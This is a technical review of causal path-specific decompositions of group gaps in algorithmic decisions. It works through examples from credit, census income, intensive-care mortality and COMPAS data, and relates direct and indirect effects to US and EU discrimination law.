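If A switches from 0 to 1 only along the path through M, the program receives R(0) and M takes the value R(1). In the first model, R(0) and R(1) are equal, so the program still approves nobody and the effect is 0. In the second model, they always differ, so the program approves everybody and the effect is 1.

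One might object that the second model is contrived. It violates faithfulness, the assumption that variables connected by an active path are associated in the data. A changes every person's R, but R is equally common in both groups. (The prediction never varies in either model, which also violates faithfulness.) Pan and colleagues assume faithfulness, so they would reject such a model.

However, faithfulness does not solve the problem. In the models in Avin and colleagues' proof, A does change how common R is. There are three equally common types of people.

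| Type | First model: R(0), R(1) | Second model: R(0), R(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, R=1 for two thirds of people if A=0 and for one third if A=1. But A changes R for everyone in the first model and for only one type of person in the second. Suppose M equals R nine times out of ten, and a program approves applicants with M=1 and R=0. Both models satisfy faithfulness and produce identical data, yet the effect of A through M alone is 0.27 in the first and 0 in the second.

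### What the FACTS shares rest on

Pan and colleagues explain FACTS with an example that has one path through each of two features and a third path through both in turn. The first feature is a recanting witness, meaning that it needs a different value on each of its two paths. The fitted equation and the person's error term give the second value, and so determine how the two values are paired, which the data alone do not.

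Averaging over orders does not generally remove this dependence. If we change the coin example so that M equals R in group 0 but is always 0 in group 1, there is also a path A → M → Ŷ. The program approves nobody in group 0 and half of group 1, so the gap is 0.50 in both models, but the Shapley shares differ.

| Path | If A does not affect the coin | If A=1 turns the coin over |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → Ŷ | 0.50 | 0.17 |
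| A → R → Ŷ | 0 | 0.17 |
| A → R → M → Ŷ | 0 | 0.17 |

Both columns sum to the gap, apart from rounding, so checking the total can't show which is right. An ordinary regression of R on A would show no difference between the groups and would produce the first column, even if the second model were true.

Access to the program doesn't solve this either. The analyst can see its output for any combination of R and M, but she still needs to know which combinations people would have had.

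### Coarser groups and stronger assumptions

The simplest remedy is to combine paths that share a witness. Under the usual assumptions, the data can determine the combined effect of all paths through neighbourhood, because the arrow from A to R then carries only one value. They can also determine the effect of a path from A to savings that does not pass through neighbourhood, which is the effect that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) targets. But a regulator may accept one of the combined paths and reject another. For example, she could not allow neighbourhood's effect on savings while forbidding the lender to use neighbourhood itself.

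An analyst can also state an assumption that fixes the missing pairing. If A can lower R but never raise it, only the second of Avin and colleagues' models is possible. The analyst might defend this assumption by arguing that belonging to a disadvantaged group never leads anyone to a wealthier neighbourhood. But the assumption is about every individual, so averages cannot confirm it.

The pairing doesn't matter if neighbourhood and savings do not interact in the program. The approval rate is then the sum of one part that depends on R and another that depends on M, and each part can be calculated from the distribution of its own variable alone. This is why the earlier lender with linear equations had a well-defined effect of 0.06 along the path through both. An analyst can check whether a classifier has such an interaction by running the program. Any lender that requires both a good neighbourhood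 and savings has one.

### Bounds on a path's effect

An analyst who does not want to assume a pairing can calculate the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this by sorting people into response types. A binary variable with one binary cause has four types: always 0, always 1, the same as its cause, and the opposite of its cause. In the coin example, the first model contains only the two "always" types and the second contains only the other two.

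The data constrain the unknown share of each combination of types through linear equations, and the path's effect is a linear function of those shares, so linear programming can find the effect's minimum and maximum. These bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. In the coin example, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the data provide no information about the effect. In the example based on Avin and colleagues' models, they are 0 and 0.27.

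Bounds can be much narrower. In a simulated dataset without hidden confounders, Wu and colleagues calculated bounds of 0.177 and 0.184 on the combined effect of a direct path and a longer path through two features. The true effect was 0.179. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.261 and 0.266, which left the sign of the effect unknown. Both new bounds were above the tolerance of 0.1, so the decisions could be judged discriminatory.

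That result comes from one set of randomly chosen equations. In another simulation, with a hidden confounder and effects measured for people with particular features, every interval was 1.0 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, while the true effect was 0.15. The calculation also grows quickly, because a binary variable has 16 response types with two binary causes and 256 with three. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need this treatment.

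### Replacing the witness with a random draw

Another approach, proposed by the statistician Iván Díaz, defines different effects by replacing one of the witness's two values with a random draw from people with the same confounders, a "recanting twin". The data can determine these effects, and each is zero if its path affects nobody. But a random draw does not preserve the relationship between a person's two values. In the simple coin example, the twin version of the effect through M is zero in both models, although the actual effect in the second model is 1.

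*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares the twin effects with the original path-specific effects in simulations where a path could help some people and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the two versions had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of settings, and the ranking of the paths differed in 15% to about 60%.

These rates do not show how often the problem would occur in practice, because Le and colleagues did not base the settings on real cases. In one scenario with a binary outcome and a binary witness, the signs often disagreed but the effects usually differed by less than 0.05. For binary outcomes, Le and colleagues also derive limits on how much the effects can differ, and an analyst can compute these limits from data.

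Rankings disagreed more often when a person's two witness values had a strong negative correlation, as they do when A=1 flips the coin. No data can reveal that correlation. The twin method also produces a fifth term meant to show that a witness is present, but the term's size did not predict when the rankings or signs would disagree.

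## Whether the causal assumptions hold in real data

Unlike the examples so far, real records don't come with a causal graph. Before splitting a gap, an analyst has to decide which variables group membership affects, whether the data leave out an important common cause, and how people came to be in the data.

### One census dataset, several graphs

The choice of graph can change the split substantially. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* uses two graphs to split the income gap between men and women in Adult, a US census dataset. In the split described earlier, education is a confounder and weekly hours is a mediator, and about 16 of the 19 points are direct. The other graph treats household role and native country as confounders, and weekly hours and occupation as mediators. The direct part is then −0.5 points, the indirect part 1.0 and the spurious part 16.8,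 or 97% of the gap. The paper interprets this second result as showing no substantial discrimination.

The second graph is hard to defend because it treats household role as a confounder. The standard fairness model does not allow an arrow from A to a confounder, but sex affects household role, which takes values such as "husband" and "wife". The same paper treats household role as a mediator in its analysis of race.

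The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that both groups appear at every level of the confounders. Comparing men and women with the same household role requires the incomes of men recorded as wives, and the data contain almost no such men. The software fills empty categories with one imaginary person for each possible outcome, which sets the chance of a low income to one half. The near-zero causal effect therefore depends partly on these imaginary people. They probably also explain why the measured gap, which should not depend on the graph, fell from 19 points to 17.4.

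The split for race also depends on which variables are treated as confounders. Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, found that White people in the Adult data were 10.4 percentage points more likely than others to have a high income. They attributed 1.5 points to the direct effect, 3.2 to indirect effects and 5.7 to spurious effects, treating age, sex and marital status as confounders. An analyst who thinks that race affects people's chances of marrying would treat marital status as a mediator instead, and some of the 5.7 points would then count as indirect.

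Grouping all non-White people together also hides differences. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* compares six pairs of racial groups and finds total effects on income ranging from −12.6 to 9.5 points, with a simple average of 0.6.

### Learning the graph from data

If analysts disagree about the graph, they could try to learn it from the data with causal discovery algorithms, which look for graphs that fit the pattern of dependence and independence among the variables. But different graphs can imply the same pattern. If education affects occupation and occupation affects income, then education and income are independent among people in the same occupation. The same is true if both arrows point the other way, or if occupation affects both education and income. Even with more data, analysts cannot tell these three graphs apart unless they add an assumption, such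 as which variable comes first in time.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known algorithms on the same Adult variables.

- The PC algorithm begins with a link between every pair of variables and removes those that the data do not seem to need. It found an arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through marital status, household role, type of employer and weekly hours.
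- Greedy equivalence search adds and removes links to improve a measure of fit. It kept the arrow from sex to income, but its graph has no causal path from race to income.
- Fast causal inference allows for hidden common causes and leaves an arrow's direction open when the data do not settle it. Of the four personal characteristics that Zanna and colleagues followed (race, sex, age and marital status), only marital status had a fully directed path to income.

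An analyst who trusted the second graph would estimate the causal contribution of race at zero, compared with 4.7 points under Kohankhaki and colleagues' hand-drawn graph. Zanna and colleagues warn that a missing path does not prove that race has no effect, since an algorithm may drop a link only because the evidence for it is weak.

Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, likewise found that different algorithms can produce different graphs, and that even slight differences between graphs can change conclusions about discrimination. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) doubts that observational data are enough on their own and suggests combining the algorithms with expert knowledge. Experts can easily rule out some arrows, such as one from income to age, but they are less help with household role or marital status, where they disagree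 with each other.

Learned graphs do better in simulations. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), predictors built on a learned graph were about as fair and accurate as those built on what the true graph implies. With 10 variables and 20 links, average unfairness fell from 0.264 for a model using every feature to 0.084 for one using the learned graph. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.343 and 0.215. Simulated data also suit the algorithms better than real records do, because the researchers choose equations that meet the algorithms' assumptions. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) uses a more realistic test, comparing learned graphs with one that experts drew for a heart failure dataset.

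### Deaths in intensive care

A correct graph of the population can still mislead if the records cover only some of its members. The largest study to split a group gap this way, *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025), compared deaths in hospital only among patients who had entered intensive care. Its Australian data come from a registry that covers 98% of the country's intensive care units and include 1,035,890 patients from 2018 to 2024, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The US data cover 38,844 White and African-American patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, of whom 4,640 were African-American. In each country's data, about 7.5% of patients died.

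The confounders are age, sex and, in Australia, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators are measures of chronic health, diagnosis and severity of illness, and whether the admission was planned. The table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, in percentage points, so a negative figure means minority patients died at a higher rate.

| | Australia | Boston |
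|---|---|---|
| Gap in deaths | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spurious | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The gaps in death rates have opposite signs in the two countries, but each part of the gap has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and were more often admitted as emergencies or for medical rather than surgical reasons, which raised their death rate. Comparing death rates alone would have suggested that the two countries had opposite problems.

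The direct effect was surprising because, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those from the minority group were more likely to survive. This effect appeared for medical admissions but not surgical ones. Plečko and colleagues think a biological cause is unlikely, since it would probably also help surgical patients, and the two minority populations have very different ancestry. Unrecorded poverty is also a poor explanation, because it should make minority patients more likely to die.

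They suggest that the effect comes from who enters intensive care. If Indigenous Australians have less access to primary care, some will reach intensive care with conditions that a family doctor would have treated earlier in other patients. These extra patients are less ill than their records would lead one to expect, so they lower the group's death rate. Suppose, for example, that 20% of severe cases and 4% of mild cases die in both groups, and the records do not show which cases are severe.

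| Per 10,000 people | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases admitted | 100 | 100 |
| Mild cases admitted | 100 | 400 |
| Deaths | 24 | 36 |
| Deaths per admission | 12% | 7.2% |

Belonging to the minority appears to lower the risk of death by 4.8 points, although it does not protect anyone and a larger share of the minority dies. The hospital's data contain only people who were admitted, and admission is a collider because both group and severity affect it. The standard fairness model does not include this kind of selection.

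Because the Australian registry is nearly complete, Plečko and colleagues could check their explanation against census figures. After adjusting for age, they found that Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age and type of admission, the apparent protection tended to be larger where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.68). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care.

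This is good evidence that selection matters, but it doesn't show that selection explains the whole direct effect. The correlation is moderate and is based on 12 groups. Higher rates of disease would also produce more admissions, and the study has no data on how common each disease is. The Boston data come from a single hospital, so the researchers could not calculate admission rates there.

Selection may also distort the other parts. Minority patients could be younger partly because poor access to care brings people into intensive care earlier in life. If so, some of the spurious part reflects the same problem as the direct part. Treating socioeconomic status as a confounder is also questionable. If being Indigenous affects a person's income and where they can live, socioeconomic status is a mediator.

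The study handles overlap better than the second Adult analysis. Plečko and colleagues removed the patients whose characteristics were most typical of only one group, up to 5% of the total, and the split hardly changed. They also found significant interactions between the direct and indirect paths in both countries, so switching the paths in a different order would change the contributions somewhat.

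### Following the patients for six months

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) extends the method to the time until death. The study follows 249,958 Australian admissions from January 2023 to July 2024, including 10,436 of Indigenous patients, and uses the national death index to find deaths after discharge.

Non-Indigenous patients' survival advantage grew for the first three weeks and then shrank. After 80 days it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but its components persisted. The indirect effect lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points at 50 days and kept growing until day 180, while their younger age increasingly offset it. The direct effect still favoured Indigenous patients and levelled off after about 50 days.

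This does not independently confirm the earlier study, since the patients come from the same registry over an overlapping period and the same selection into intensive care applies. Plečko adds that remoteness may confound the results, because it is related to Indigenous status and can affect both how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare after discharge. The paper leaves the size of any such confounding to future work.

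### What a model would learn from these records

Both studies split gaps in recorded deaths, not in a classifier's predictions. Their results still matter for any model that a hospital trains on the same records, because Plecko and Bareinboim's theorem implies that the gap in an optimal score has the same estimated parts as the gap in the outcome it predicts.

In the invented example, a model that sees a patient's group but not the severity of the case would predict a 7.2% risk of death for minority patients and 12% for majority patients. An auditor who switched the group entry would find a direct effect of 4.8 percentage points. This effect is real for the model, because it uses the patient's group, but the same gap in the death records results from selection.

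The scores are right on average for patients already in intensive care, but they would be dangerous if the hospital used them to decide whom to admit. A severe case has a 20% risk of death in either group, but the model would give a minority patient a lower risk score, and the hospital might give the bed to someone else. Without the group as an input, the model would give everyone a risk of about 8.6%. That removes the direct effect, but among admitted patients the score would be too high for the minority and too low for the majority.

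### A mortgage gap with missing variables

The main difficulty with mortgage data is missing information. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) examines 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. From a sample of 30,000 applications, it estimates a total effect of race of 7.9 points and splits it as follows.

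| Part | Points | 95% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 23% |
| Through finances | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 | 77% |

The part of the gap that runs through finances consists of 2.4 points from debt relative to income, 1.6 from credit score, 1.4 from income and 0.7 from loan size relative to property value. The outcome is the lender's recorded decision, whether a person or a program made it, although the paper presents its subject as AI-driven credit decisions.

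Rajamanickam estimates the random-draw (interventional) versions of these effects. The paper's causal graph includes hidden factors, such as inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment, that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Rajamanickam says the method still works if, among applicants from similar neighbourhoods, race is unrelated to any hidden cause of finances or denial.

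The proof does not support this. It equates the denial rate that would result if everyone in a group were given the same finances with the denial rate of those in the group who actually have those finances. The two rates can differ if a hidden cause, such as family wealth, affects both finances and denial, because applicants with good finances are then more likely to come from wealthy families. The proof in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* takes the same step, but only after assuming that no such hidden cause exists. Kohankhaki and colleagues state the same requirement.

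A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose half the applicants in each group have family wealth. Lenders ignore race and finances, and deny 24% of applicants without family wealth and none with it. Good finances are distributed as follows.

| Share with good finances | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Without family wealth | 20% | 50% |
| With family wealth | 60% | 90% |

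In the example, lenders deny 12% of each group, and the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. Although the example meets all of the paper's stated conditions for the formula, the formula gives a direct effect of race that lowers Black applicants' denial rate by 3 points and an indirect effect through finances that raises it by 3. This happens because good finances are a stronger sign of family wealth among Black applicants than among White applicants. Among applicants with good finances, lenders deny 6% of Black applicants and 8.6% of White applicants. Among those with poor finances, they deny 16% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants.

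Rajamanickam also calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. That claim depends on a second proof, which assumes that greater financial distress never lowers an applicant's chance of denial. One step of the proof also requires the chance of denial to rise more and more slowly as distress increases, but the paper does not assume this. The true direct effect could therefore be smaller than 1.9 points.

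The credit scores are another weak point because the study has no actual scores. It infers them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for denial for the rest. So for a denied applicant, the supposed cause of the decision is inferred from the decision itself. If a lender charges Black applicants higher rates than White applicants with the same credit history, the method will infer lower scores for them and count the lender's discrimination as an effect of their finances. Rajamanickam treats the errors in the inferred scores as ordinary measurement error that probably makes the indirect part too small, but that doesn't follow when the errors depend on the lender's decisions.

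The graph is also uncertain because it treats the income and racial make-up of an applicant's neighbourhood as confounders, but segregation may make them effects of race. According to Rajamanickam, reclassifying them as mediators would increase the indirect part of the gap and reduce the direct part.

The direct estimate is close to the 2-point gap that Bhutta and colleagues found among similar applicants in confidential data with real credit scores. That is mildly reassuring, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two studies cover different years and places and control for different factors.

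Kohankhaki and colleagues studied 466,566 home loan records from Washington State in 2016, using only loan amount and income as mediators. Lenders accepted White applicants 4.1 percentage points more often than others, and the researchers attribute 5.5 points to the direct effect of race, −0.5 to indirect effects and −0.9 to spurious ones. Because the mediators leave out credit history, the direct effect would include both lenders' use of race and their use of credit scores that differ by race, and the analysis can't separate the two.

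### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden cause can use sensitivity analysis to find how strong that cause would have to be to change her conclusion. In the family wealth example, the error in the estimated direct effect is proportional to the effect of wealth on denial. The error is 3 points if wealth lowers the denial rate by 24 points, and 1 point if wealth lowers it by 8. Someone who knew roughly how much wealth affects denial could then judge whether to trust an estimate of 1.9 points.

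In 2019 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues applied this idea to counterfactual fairness. They allowed the error terms in a model's equations to be correlated, as they would be if the variables shared a hidden cause, and looked for the largest violation of fairness at each strength of correlation. According to Zanna and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Fawkes and colleagues shows that conclusions about causal fairness can depend on the assumptions about hidden causes.

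Rajamanickam's study uses a common sensitivity analysis, the E-value, and reports that a hidden factor could explain away the direct effect only if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68 each. For example, the factor might be 1.68 times as common among Black applicants and make denial 1.68 times as likely. That figure is for the central estimate, however. For the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the formula gives only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant. The calculation also covers only hidden factors linked to both race and denial. In the family wealth example, wealth is equally common in both groups, so an analyst who checked only for factors linked to race and denial would not suspect it.

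Another way to allow for hidden causes is to report bounds, as Rho and colleagues did for the COMPAS risk score. The table shows how many percentage points each path contributes to the difference in the share of defendants who score above 5 out of 10, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American minus all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
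| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The intervals for age and sex are wide, and several include both positive and negative values. The interval for race is narrow because of the graph, not because the result is stronger. Rho and colleagues used fast causal inference and background knowledge to choose a single graph for each comparison, and the one for race has no causal path to the score. The direct and indirect parts are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious part must equal the whole gap. Pan and colleagues' graph of the same data includes a path from race through prior crimes to the prediction. If that path exists, some of the 25 points are indirect.

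The method can average over several candidate graphs, which would have shown this uncertainty. Even then, the intervals would not be worst-case limits. The method samples many models that fit the data and reports the range containing 95% of the resulting effects. When two models fit equally well, how often each is sampled depends on the researchers' initial assumptions.

Some of this uncertainty can be avoided for a classifier. Rerunning the COMPAS program with each defendant's age changed would replace the interval of 3 to 45 points for the direct contribution with a single figure. Separating the indirect and spurious contributions would still require assumptions about how age is related to criminal records.

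## Whether a path's share shows discrimination or tells what to change

Even if nobody disputes how an auditor has split a gap among causal paths, she still has to show that a path's share amounts to discrimination and predict what would happen if the lender changed its program.

### Matching paths to legal doctrines

Zhang and Bareinboim link the direct part of a gap to disparate treatment, because it shows that the decision rule uses the attribute. They link the indirect and spurious parts to disparate impact, which covers neutral rules with unequal results. Plecko and Bareinboim also read disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects, but they let a disparate-impact claim rest on any path that produces a large gap. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, treat limits on both direct and indirect effects as a formal version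 of disparate treatment. In the running example, the 0.18 that runs through savings therefore falls under disparate impact in the first two accounts and disparate treatment in the third.

An employer can defend against a disparate-impact claim by pleading business necessity. Under Title VII, the federal employment law, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The defence in effect exempts some causal paths. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a company hires on education alone, and the whole 100-point gap runs along a back-door path. They count this path as justified because the business needs educated staff.

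To settle whether a threshold may enlarge an exempt effect, Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish weak from strong business necessity.

| Status of the path | Effect in the score | Effect the threshold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not exempt | Zero | Zero |
| Weak necessity | Same as in the recorded outcome | Zero |
| Strong necessity | Same as in the recorded outcome | Any size |

In the earlier hiring example with a continuous measure of qualifications, the indirect part was 0.05 in the score and 0.10 in the decisions. If a court exempts this path under strong necessity, the company passes the test for it, but under weak necessity the company fails because the threshold added 0.05 to the indirect part. A company with a fixed threshold can meet the weak standard only if the threshold's effects happen to cancel out. A company that hires each applicant with probability equal to their score always meets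 it, but few employers would want to hire this way.

Both standards require the score to reproduce the effect in the recorded outcome exactly, so a company that reduced the effect would also fail. This is odd for a defence, which normally permits an inequality without requiring it. Plecko and Bareinboim do not follow this requirement themselves. In their COMPAS example, an imagined court exempts the indirect and spurious paths. The auditors find a smaller indirect effect in the score than in recorded reoffending and do not consider this a concerning violation. They object to the score's direct effect, which the court had not exempted.

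### Why the match is loose

The same program can be lawful or unlawful depending on why somebody wrote it. The lender described earlier ignores group membership but uses savings and neighbourhood. Its manager may have added neighbourhood because it predicts repayment, or to keep out group 0. The direct part is zero and every path has the same share in both cases, but in the second the lender is discriminating on purpose. US courts have long looked beyond a rule's neutral wording. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that did not mention race but excused people from a literacy test if their ancestors could vote in 1866.

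Zhang and Bareinboim give a similar practice, redlining, as an example of discrimination through a confounder. In redlining, banks deny services to areas with particular racial compositions. If segregation determines where people live, neighbourhood is a mediator and redlining produces an indirect effect. Neither label shows whether the bank chose the areas for their racial make-up.

People may also want a direct effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college that considers race directly, as affirmative action, while trying to remove the indirect influence race has through culturally biased tests. Zhang and Bareinboim propose a numerical test for such policies, under which a preference for the disadvantaged group is "narrowly tailored" if it narrows the remaining gap without reversing it. For the earlier linear lender with a confounder, a gap of 0.20 remains without the direct effect,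 so any preference worth up to 0.20 would pass. The phrase comes from constitutional law, where a government body must also show a compelling purpose, so a policy could pass the numerical test and still be illegal. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

Someone has to judge which mediators are legitimate, because a causal graph does not show this. In Nilforoshan and colleagues' main example, race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect test scores both by preparing applicants better for college and by giving them access to coaching for the test. A committee might accept the first path and reject the second, but it sees only a single score that combines both effects.

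Sometimes a statute determines which paths are objectionable. In Pan and colleagues' census analysis, the largest path from sex to predicted income ran through marital status. An economist might accept that path, but a US lender could not use it, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by marital status as well as by sex. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that some mediators are part of the protected attribute, the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact cannot match the distinction between direct and indirect paths.

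### Disparate impact in current US and EU law

The legal weight of the indirect part has recently changed in the United States. Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims based on unequal results since 1977, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The agency argues that the Act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, contains no wording that supports disparate-impact claims (WBK, *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to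 ECOA Regulations*).

The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the credit rule in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

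An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. For a lender like the one in the running example, the direct part of 0.22 would interest any regulator. The rule change did not affect the lender's program or the split, but the 0.18 that runs through savings now matters mainly to private plaintiffs, and whether it matters depends on which statute they use.

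EU law forbids both direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage counts as indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and the victim does not have to prove intent. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as part of such a justification. Accuracy is a much weaker justification for direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on statistical grounds.

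EU law's distinction between direct and indirect discrimination does not match the distinction between direct and indirect effects in a causal graph either. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. In a causal graph, pregnancy would be a mediator between sex and the hiring decision, so the effect would be indirect.

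### Predicting the gap after a change

Decompositions are often meant to guide repairs. To predict the gap after a policy removes one path, Zhang and Bareinboim delete that path's term from the causal explanation formula. In their logistic example the gap is 0.352. They predict that it would fall to 0.277 without the direct path, 0.306 without the indirect path and 0.121 without the spurious path, so they recommend removing the spurious path.

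In the example, the chance of a favourable label is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is 0 for group 0 and 1.75 for group 1. The direct path contributes 0.5 of the 1.75, the mediator 0.25 and the confounder 1. To disable a path, someone must choose a value for the program to use in place of the real one. The next table compares Zhang and Bareinboim's predictions with the gap that results from giving everyone group 0's value or group 1's value.

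| Path removed | Gap predicted by deleting the term | Everyone given group 0's value | Everyone given group 1's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Indirect | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.290 |
| Spurious | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.121 |

The prediction for the direct path is right if everyone gets group 0's value, and the prediction for the spurious path is right if everyone gets group 1's. The prediction for the indirect path is wrong in both cases. Removing the spurious path is still the best choice in every column, so the recommendation holds, but giving all applicants group 0's confounder value would leave a gap about 1.5 times as large as predicted.

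A lender in the running example can stop using group membership in the three ways described earlier, or it can refit the model without A. We assume the two groups are equally large.

| Program | Approval, group 0 | Approval, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Scores everyone as A=0 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Scores everyone as A=1 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Averages the two scores | 0.43 | 0.565 | 0.135 |
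| Refitted to its own outputs without A | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.156 |

The last row most resembles ordinary practice, in which a developer drops a column and retrains the model. The refitted model approves 23% of applicants without savings and 75% of those with savings. Savings now partly stand in for group membership, because most applicants who have them belong to group 1. The gap falls by 0.244, which matches none of the direct shares from the earlier methods (0.22, 0.265 and 0.31). The result also depends on the mix of groups among applicants. If 80% of applicants belonged to group 1, the refitted model would leave a gap of 0.175, even though both groups' approval rates under the original program would be unchanged. If the developer applied a threshold of one half to the refitted scores, the lender would approve all applicants with savings and no others, and the gap would be 0.30.

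The repair with the smallest gap in the table is also not necessarily the best one. Scoring everyone as A=0 leaves a gap of only 0.09, but it rejects more of group 1 and leaves group 0's approval rate unchanged. Scoring everyone as A=1 leaves twice that gap but raises group 0's approval rate from 32% to 54%. The lender would then approve 63% of all applicants instead of 52%, and it may be unwilling to make the extra loans.

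### Models built to make the prediction come true

Plečko and Bareinboim compared the two approaches on census and COMPAS data. They trained models with chosen effects removed and compared the drop in the gap with the size of the deleted terms. The two did not differ significantly for any of the three effects, which they take as further support for their method.

This agreement is weak evidence about ordinary repairs. The training in the experiment holds the other effects at their values in the recorded outcome, so removing one part must lower the gap by exactly that part. The agreement therefore shows that the training worked. When a developer drops a column and retrains, nothing holds the other effects fixed, so they can change too.

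Forcing an effect to zero can also change parts of a model that nobody objected to. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, using a linear example with an attribute, a confounder and two mediators. The unfair paths are the direct one and those through the first mediator. One published method sets both the direct coefficient and the first mediator's total influence on the outcome to zero. Another limits only the combined effect of the unfair paths, and a developer can meet that limit by setting the direct coefficient to zero and cutting the attribute's link to the first mediator. Both remove the same unfair effect, but they change the confounder's coefficient by different amounts. Tang and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one altered coefficient to another, and they call the problem "disguised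 procedural unfairness".

Their own method fits the model without a fairness constraint, then replaces the input to each objectionable arrow with a reference value. In the running example, it scores everyone as A=0 or everyone as A=1. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they choose the values that most benefit the least advantaged people, which here means A=1. This makes the choice of baseline, which seemed only technical in the decomposition, an explicit moral choice about whom the repair should help.

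### The accuracy lost by blocking a path

Removing an effect usually makes predictions worse. Plečko and Bareinboim define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in the best model's error when one more effect must be zero, on top of any constraints already imposed. These excess losses add up to the total increase in error from removing every effect. To compare paths, they divide the reduction in the gap from removing each effect by its excess loss.

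A linear example shows where the cost comes from. Let half of the population be in each group, and let

M = A + noise

Y = A + M + noise,

where both noise terms have variance 1. The gap in average predictions is 2, half of it direct and half indirect. Removing the direct effect from the best model adds 0.25 to the average squared error. Removing the indirect effect as well adds another 1.75, although it closes no more of the gap. (For these values, the formulas in Plečko and Bareinboim's paper give 0.5 and 2.0. Their models have no constant term, and one step in their calculation treats A and M as independent.) If the effects are removed in the other order, the indirect effect costs 1.25 and the direct effect 0.75.

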